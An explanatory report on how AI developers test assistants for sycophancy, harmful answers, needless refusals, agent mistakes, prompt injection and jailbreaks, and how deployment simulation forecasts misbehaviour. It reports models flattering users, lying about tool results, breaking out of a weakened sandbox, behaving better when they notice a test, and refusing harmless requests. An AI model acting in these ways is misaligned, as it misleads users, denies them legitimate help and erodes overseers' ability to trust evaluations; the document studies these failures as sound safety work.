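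A tester's doubts about a model may reflect personal taste. Someone who dislikes a chatty style, for instance, might object to a model that most people would find friendly. But once someone has named a fault, judgements about it can be fairly consistent. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5,000 responses for sycophancy, and their scores had a correlation of 0.95, where the maximum is 1. Each model correctly identified which of five kinds of response it was reading only about 58% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Their average scores also differed, at 0.046 and 0.146 for responses designed to avoid sycophancy. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because including these responses widened the range of scores, and two language models may share the same blind spots. Still, graders who agree this well on which answers are more flattering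 are measuring something beyond personal taste.

A doubt need not be correct to justify an investigation. If a tester feels that a model validates people too much, the developer can write a few hundred prompts that would reveal flattery and run them on both versions. OpenAI could have done this in April 2025. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions, though those sets may not have exposed the fault. sjadler (2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a test would have shown if the company had run one. Many early tests checked whether a model agreed with a stated opinion or a false claim. But Cheng and colleagues point out that a model that answers "You did what's right for you" to someone who confesses a mistake is flattering the person while disagreeing with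 the literal statement.

False alarms are a more serious difficulty. If testers are uneasy about every candidate, the developer will either release very little or learn to ignore them. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how often doubts are justified. Let p be the probability that a doubt points to a serious fault, d the probability that an investigation finds the fault if it exists, H the harm from releasing the model, and D the cost of the delay, including what users lose by waiting for improvements. A hold pays when

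p × d × H > D

If a fault would do 20 times as much harm as the delay, and investigations find half of all real faults, then the delay is worthwhile only when more than 10% of doubts are justified. Delaying a change to the assistant's tone by a week does little harm, so even fairly unreliable testers would be right often enough to justify it. The same testers might not be right often enough to justify delaying an update that fixes a security hole. The sensible response to false alarms is to record the doubts and what came of them, so that the developer can estimate how often doubts are justified instead of arguing about it.

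Releasing a doubtful update is risky even if the developer can withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A rollback can't undo advice that people have already followed. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault and on having a good version to go back to. HH's flattery was so blatant that users mocked it publicly, but milder flattery might stay in place for months. Something like this seems to have happened with GG, the version from late March that OpenAI restored in HH's place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, so it made GG the default again.

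### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes the sycophancy testing that the April review had lacked. In the offline test, models answered a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke flattery. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. OpenAI also took a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's responses to free users and 75% less common in its responses to paying users.

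This was a better use of an A/B test than the one in April, because OpenAI counted sycophantic responses instead of relying on whether users liked them. The live result is also close to the 64% fall in the offline test, which suggests that the fixed messages were reasonably realistic. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and if the test relied on a similar grader, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the related worry that training against visible flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice, though it grants that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term.

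Two months later OpenAI updated GPT-5 again to handle people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, and responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. The company also added a test for emotional reliance, which its researchers had been studying outside the release process in April. Psychiatrists at Stanford University also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

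*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, from outside the companies, that uses long conversations. A language model plays a user who is confidently mistaken and never gives in. For up to 25 turns, this simulated user presses the assistant with a new argument each time, choosing from 24 tactics such as emotional appeals and plain contradiction. One set of 100 questions rests on false factual assumptions, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 rest on stereotypes. A separate grader rates each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, down to 0, for stating the user's false belief as a general truth. Tang and colleagues call a score of 0 a collapse.

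| Model | False facts: collapse within 5 turns | False facts: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra had given in to stereotypes in a fifth of the conversations after 25 turns, but a developer that stopped after five would have concluded that it never does. The figures for false facts include a few questions, between 2% and 8%, on which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. For models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in, so ignorance does not explain most of them.

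Few users argue with an assistant for 25 turns about a topic like traffic lights, so these rates do not predict ordinary use. Each set had only 100 questions, so the nine-point gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on false facts could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the answers, including its own. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

Another comparison, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), covers ten models' responses to conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT 5.4 was in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was again among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work. A developer that tested mainly office tasks would therefore underestimate the sycophancy of an assistant that people also ask for personal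 advice.

A model can improve on one sycophancy test while getting worse on another. Tülu 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, became 5.2 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure between its training on example answers and its final version. Over the same period, it became 8.7 points more likely to echo users' opinions. A single sycophancy score in a system card could hide either change.

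### OpenAI's promises and its 2026 releases

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to give spot checks more weight in the final decision. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates. In some cases it would let volunteers try a new version before launch.

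Some of this is visible in 2026, for instance in the separate system cards for the August and October updates of ChatGPT. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports six tests for users under 18, including one of emotional reliance, and the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations (roughly, tests of whether the model acts as its developers intend) that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It adopted these after a security incident and because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, so the flattery episode had little to do with them. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the promise, since it rested partly on a problem with the model's honesty. Before May 2025, OpenAI would not necessarily have blocked a launch for that reason.

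It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether spot checks now carry more weight, because the public doesn't learn what testers said about a model or who overruled them. Commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version of the assistant wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal is similar to one of the measures on which HH had won, whether users came back daily.

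In 2025 OpenAI committed itself to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements" even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2026 it released an update that had done significantly worse than its predecessor on one such measurement, simulated conversations about self-harm, but not in trials with live users. OpenAI had looked for bad responses in the live trial, which is far better evidence than a count of thumbs-up ratings. But it put off investigating the worse simulated results until after the launch.

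## Testing an assistant for harm and for needless refusal

In April 2025 OpenAI's release process had many tests for requests that its policies forbid, but none for flattery. The disallowed-content tests cover subjects such as violence, sexual content, self-harm and extremism.

### From a policy to a pass rate

Suppose a developer's policy forbids helping anyone spy on another adult. Staff collect prompts that the rule covers, such as a request for a way to read a partner's messages in secret. The release candidate answers each prompt, and a grader marks each answer safe or unsafe under the policy. An outright refusal counts as safe, and so does a reply that declines to help with the spying but talks about the jealousy behind it. If 970 of 1,000 answers are safe, the pass rate is 97%.

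This measure appears in OpenAI's *evaluations hub*, a collection of the company's safety results, as "not_unsafe". A model that refused every request would score 100% on it, so OpenAI also uses "not_overrefuse", the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The most revealing prompts for this second measure are harmless ones that resemble forbidden ones. Someone who asks how to find spying software on their own phone uses many of the same words as the jealous partner, and a model that reacts only to the words will refuse both.

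Graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model answers safely 99% of the time, and the grader catches every unsafe answer but wrongly fails 1% of the safe ones, about half of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found "noticeable slippage" in some of Anthropic's harmlessness results for its November 2026 models. He was not worried, because most of the scores were still very high and he suspected that Claude Fable 5.2 was often right and the grading criteria were wrong. That is plausible at such high scores, but confirming it requires reading the failed answers.

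### Prompts chosen for past failures

When models began scoring near the maximum on its standard tests, OpenAI added harder ones that it calls Production Benchmarks. These use conversations based on real use, which makes them more realistic because an earlier message can change what a later one means.

As OpenAI again warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, failure rates on these prompts are not the failure rates in ordinary traffic, and the two can differ greatly. For example, an old model might fail in 1,000 out of a million conversations, or 0.1%, and the developer might turn those 1,000 into a test. If a new model answers 800 of them safely, it fails 20% of the test, but those 200 failures are only 0.02% of the million conversations.

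The test also leaves out the 999,000 conversations that the old model handled well. If the new model fails in 0.1% of those, it has another 999 failures, and its overall rate is 0.12%, slightly worse than the old model's. The 80% pass rate shows that the new model has fixed most of the old faults but not whether it has new ones, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. Some of the fixes may also be luck, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the old model would also pass some of these prompts on a second try.

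OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training to refuse. On jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help only 5.8% of the time, against 97.3% for Astra. Sol's score is so low largely because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. In a separate test on requests about severe biological harm, 94.3% of Sol's answers were safe. Astra's gain still seems real, because half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

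### Weighing the two errors

A developer choosing between release candidates has to look at harmful compliance and needless refusal together. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current model | 94% | 95% |
| Candidate A | 97% | 97% |
| Candidate B | 99% | 92% |

Candidate A is better than the current model on both counts (a Pareto improvement), so it is the better choice however one weighs safety against helpfulness. The choice between A and B depends on that weighting. Suppose users send 10,000 requests on a sensitive subject, of which 100 are harmful. Candidate A gives 3 unsafe answers and refuses 297 harmless requests. Candidate B gives 1 unsafe answer and refuses 792 harmless requests. B is therefore better only if one unsafe answer is worse than about 250 needless refusals, which is surely true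 of help with a biological weapon but not of a tasteless joke.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a Pareto improvement for GPT-6 Astra on unsafe and harmless requests in general. The company's results for biology are more mixed:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe harm: safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
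| Harmless: not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Dual-use requests could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every row. Compared with Sol, it is much safer but refuses twice as many harmless requests, 2.2% instead of 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found a larger trade-off when it tested a version with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Given what a biological weapon could do, OpenAI's choice is easy to defend, but it means that biologists will have more of their legitimate questions refused.

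Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, moved the other way in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested it as an agent (an assistant that carries out tasks with tools), without the extra safeguards used in production. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones least often. In ordinary conversation, it rarely refused harmless requests. It gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. "Broadly comparable" to Opus 5 is a fair overall verdict, but the gains and losses affect different people.

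A developer can also shift the balance by adjusting the classifiers around a model. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they were, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a false alarm usually meant a weaker answer rather than none.

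According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company says the new safeguards are equally robust. Fewer blocks alone don't show this, since a classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also block less. The claim's reliability depends on how well Anthropic tested the safeguards against people trying to get past them.

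### When the danger lies in the context

A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is ordinary from someone with toothache but alarming from someone who said ten messages earlier that they had nothing left to live for. A test that grades each question separately would not distinguish between the two cases.

OpenAI therefore tested Astra on sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also ran these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on every set.

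In a fixed conversation, the user's next message doesn't depend on the release candidate's last reply. OpenAI also uses simulated users who react to each reply, and it grades every reply instead of only the last. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of replies that are safe, so a high score can make long conversations seem safer than they are. If 99% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

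*Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 94% of the model's responses in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm were appropriate, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, which check, for example, whether the model refers people to crisis services. It is therefore unclear how much of the 30-point gap comes from the model and how much from the change in grading.

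Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which followed in June 2026, got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic also saw room for improvement in child safety. It largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt. Those instructions apply only on claude.ai, so a company that builds a companion app on the same model has to write and test its own.

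Opus 5 also gave longer and more detailed responses than Anthropic wanted in some harm-reduction conversations, where the aim is to make a dangerous habit less dangerous. Detail can be a fault in these conversations even if it would earn points on a medical test.

In other medical conversations, an answer may do harm by leaving something out. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, scored 53.2 on HealthBench, an older and broader test than HealthBench Professional. That was 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol after adjustment for length. Its answers were about 45% shorter on average, and OpenAI says they covered fewer of the details on the graders' lists. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.8, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for Astra. Many people will prefer the shorter answers, but the scores don't show whether the missing details were padding or advice about when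 to see a doctor.

OpenAI sets stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users it knows or believes to be under 18. It also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The company tested Astra's behaviour towards this group with the age protections switched on. The biggest gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were in the category for eating disorders and the one covering age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. These results are a poor guide to what happens when ChatGPT takes a 15-year-old for an adult, since the accuracy of the age estimate then matters as much as the model's behaviour.

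Needless refusal also does harm here, because parents and teachers have good reasons to ask how abusers approach children. *Section 8* reports that Mythos Preview refused 0.04% of harmless child-safety prompts, compared with 0.67% for Opus 4.6. The reduction matters even though the earlier rate was already low, because the people affected may be trying to protect a child.

### When the harm is an action

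An agent with access to email, a browser or a payment system can do damage even if everything it writes is polite and lawful, so testers have to examine what it did before its final message. OpenAI gives its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI counts how often the model causes an unintended outcome, with and without instructions on when to stop and ask for approval. These instructions, called a confirmation policy, are included by default for users.

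| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 82% lower than Sol's without the policy and 42% lower with it, which is how people use the product. The gap was smaller with the policy because Sol also behaved much better with clear instructions. The policy made almost no difference to how often Astra sent data to the wrong place. Sol was also a weak baseline. The commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* judges Sol a lot worse than Claude's Opus and Fable models in this area.

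These tasks are deliberately awkward, so Astra's 4.3% rate of spending money without permission won't hold in ordinary use. An agent could also lower its rate by asking for approval at every step, but that would make it nearly useless. OpenAI measured both missed violations and needless refusals by the automatic reviewer in dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. The reviewer is a separate model that can reject a risky action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI checked how many deliberately disallowed actions the reviewer caught and how many of 5,000 unedited requests from employees' use it turned down.

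Agents such as dots also work for much longer than a chat assistant, and their permissions may change along the way. In one test, OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks and often left it to infer what it was now allowed to do. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but short tests would have understated the problem, as they do with sycophancy.

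An agent that reads web pages or email can also encounter instructions a stranger has hidden there, an attack known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI had trained the model with the same family of automated attackers, so an outside test by the company Gray Swan is more informative. That test used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

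The two results for Astra are less different than they look. If attempts were independent, a 0.6% success rate per attempt would give about a 9% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Anyone who hides instructions on a popular web page can try them on every agent that visits, so even a very low rate per attempt leaves some users exposed.

In Anthropic's agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection, whether it was writing code, operating a computer or browsing. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

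Anthropic's latest models also stay within technical limits more often. Help Net Security describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so the correct behaviour was usually to fail. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than other recent Claude models, which makes the result less certain.

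### What red teaming can find

Red teamers look for faults that no existing test covers, and they can change their approach when something doesn't work. Before launching its agent dots, OpenAI had internal and external testers act as adversaries in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. Their attempts to send data to outside addresses generally failed, but they found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive disclosures and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, and the same problems did not recur when it repeated some of the scenarios. It launched dots while still working on other known weaknesses, because the remaining attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

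The findings also depend on what testers have access to. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI could use the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and added protections against them. The two searches may have applied different standards, but the outside testers' result didn't mean that there were no jailbreaks left to find.

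Once red teamers find a successful attack, the developer can run it against every later model. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra and found no material regressions. Rerunning old attacks helps developers catch known faults that return, but a model that resists all of them may still fail against a new one.

Red teaming can't estimate how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, because testers deliberately try to cause it. Finding no faults doesn't prove much either. In one automated test, OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which dots received 500 emails each, 166 of them attacks, and no attack succeeded. When there are no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n, or about 3% per simulation in this test. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones OpenAI's software wrote, and real attackers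 may use different ones.

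## Predicting how often an assistant will misbehave once released

Red teaming and challenging prompts can show that a release candidate is capable of failing, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI forecasts that rate with deployment simulation, its method of using the candidate to replay past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with how ChatGPT models behaved after release.

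### Replaying past conversations

Suppose someone planning a trip sends ChatGPT three messages, and the third asks it to check the time of a train. To simulate the release of a new model, OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the third message, removes the old model's answer, and has the new model write its own. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
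2. The candidate writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list, then freezes the instructions for the model that grades each kind.
5. The grader counts the answers that show each kind of misbehaviour. Their share of all the new answers is the forecast.
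6. After release, the same grader scores real answers from the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

OpenAI keeps the grader unchanged because a stricter one would flag more misbehaviour even if the model stayed the same. But the last step then compares the forecast only with the same grader's later results. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match those results exactly while the true rate of lying is twice as high.

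Williams and colleagues write r_c(X→Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y, and r_c(X) for the rate when users talk to X itself. The forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, is r_c(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2), and the rate it should match is r_c(GPT-5.4). They measure the gap between the two as a multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual rate, actual rate / forecast)

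A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. Ratios suit rare behaviour because being off by 9 per 100,000 hardly matters when the actual rate is 300, but matters a lot when it is 10. The formula fails if either rate is zero, so the researchers convert K cases in N answers into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero cases in 200,000 answers then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

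The count can serve as a forecast because the sample is representative of the conversations OpenAI drew it from. But this study excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts are therefore a weaker guide to how ChatGPT will behave when, for example, a student uploads an essay.

The rates are also per answer, not per person. At 10 faults per 100,000 answers, someone who receives 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of encountering the fault at least once, if failures are independent and equally likely for every user.

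Each simulated conversation contains only one answer from the new model, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If a new model gradually made users dependent on it, the simulation would leave out most of that influence. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background.

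Forecasts for the three later models gave 60 comparisons with actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For an actual rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Just knowing whether a fault will become more or less common is useful for a release decision. Among behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the 13 cases that also had results on challenging prompts, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%).

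Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test could not show any change, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. With so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance. When smaller changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the challenging prompts in 16.

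Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, which assumes that each misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 are below, in cases per 100,000 answers. The errors are calculated from the rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
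|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best. GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had done, or invented results from them, three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was almost exact. The last row, on calculator hacking, is the worst failure in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The method predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. The forecast for emotional reliance was also in the wrong direction.

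Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score for each category was

−[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)]

where k is the observed share of bad answers and p is the forecast. A lower score is better, because the formula penalises a forecast that made the actual result look improbable. Common behaviours have the most influence on the average. If the researchers had left out fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, so this result is weak evidence that the method is no better than assuming no change. But it is equally weak evidence for the method.

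Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did much better where rates changed substantially. It had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is less impressive than it sounds because, by definition, assuming no change gives an error of at least 1.5-fold in every category of the first group and less than 1.5-fold in every category of the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change. Still, assuming no change can never reveal a new problem, whereas a developer that had seen the simulation's forecast for lying about tools before launch would have had good reason to investigate.

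OpenAI made that forecast after launch. It had registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so those results could not have influenced the new forecasts. The March forecasts were not significantly more accurate than either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or estimates based on challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

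The researchers later found two mistakes that had favoured their own method. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the estimates from challenging prompts. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

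### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue real user conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates of misbehavior comes from the simulated conditions.

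The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the live service, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the 21-fold error came from a technical problem and is unlikely to recur, but only forecasts for later models can confirm this.

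Changes in what people ask may be harder to deal with. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, which OpenAI can make at any time. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from the most recent conversations, which should help with seasonal changes such as the start of a school term. Recent conversations won't help much if a new model has a new tool, because they contain no requests to use it.

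### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a failure occurs in a share q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n conversations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

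The same formula explains the 3/n limit that applies when a test finds no failures at all. The probability of a clean sample is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% confidence limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − q) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

For small q, log(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a sample of a million conversations contains no failures, we can rule out failure rates above about three in a million. A product with 500 million conversations a week could still have up to about 1,500 failures a week.

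The rule also holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. False alarms inflate the estimates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which may exceed the true rate of several behaviours in the study.

Seeing a failure once also isn't enough to measure how common it is. When a sample contains K cases, the count typically varies by about √K through chance, so an estimate based on ten cases is uncertain by roughly a third. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

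Williams and colleagues set a stricter condition for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The audit found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If the assumption holds, this rules out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, because a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and very rarely fewer than ten. The assumption has little support. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

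For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which the developer samples more of the conversations where failures are likely and then corrects for this. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, but only in the 1% that concern medicines. Within that group it occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A sample of 500,000 conversations about medicines would contain about five failures, and the developer could multiply the observed rate by 1% to estimate the overall rate. A random sample of the same size would probably contain none. But the method works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are. If some occur in conversations about cooking, the estimate will be too low, and the developer won't be able to tell from the medical sample.

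Developers can also try each prompt many times to find which ones carry some risk. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe in a simulation that tries it once. Researchers can then use the riskiest prompts in a small set to estimate how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set would be, much as engineers estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. This could predict much rarer failures than simple counting can, but it relies on the pattern in the small set continuing in the larger one.

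Red teaming doesn't need this assumption, because testers search directly for failures. For the most serious harms, proof that a failure exists may be enough, since a developer would want to fix a fault that helps someone build a weapon no matter how rarely it occurs.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness threatens any forecast based on tests, because a model that behaves better under test makes the results too favourable.

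Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 full records of conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional test suites. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

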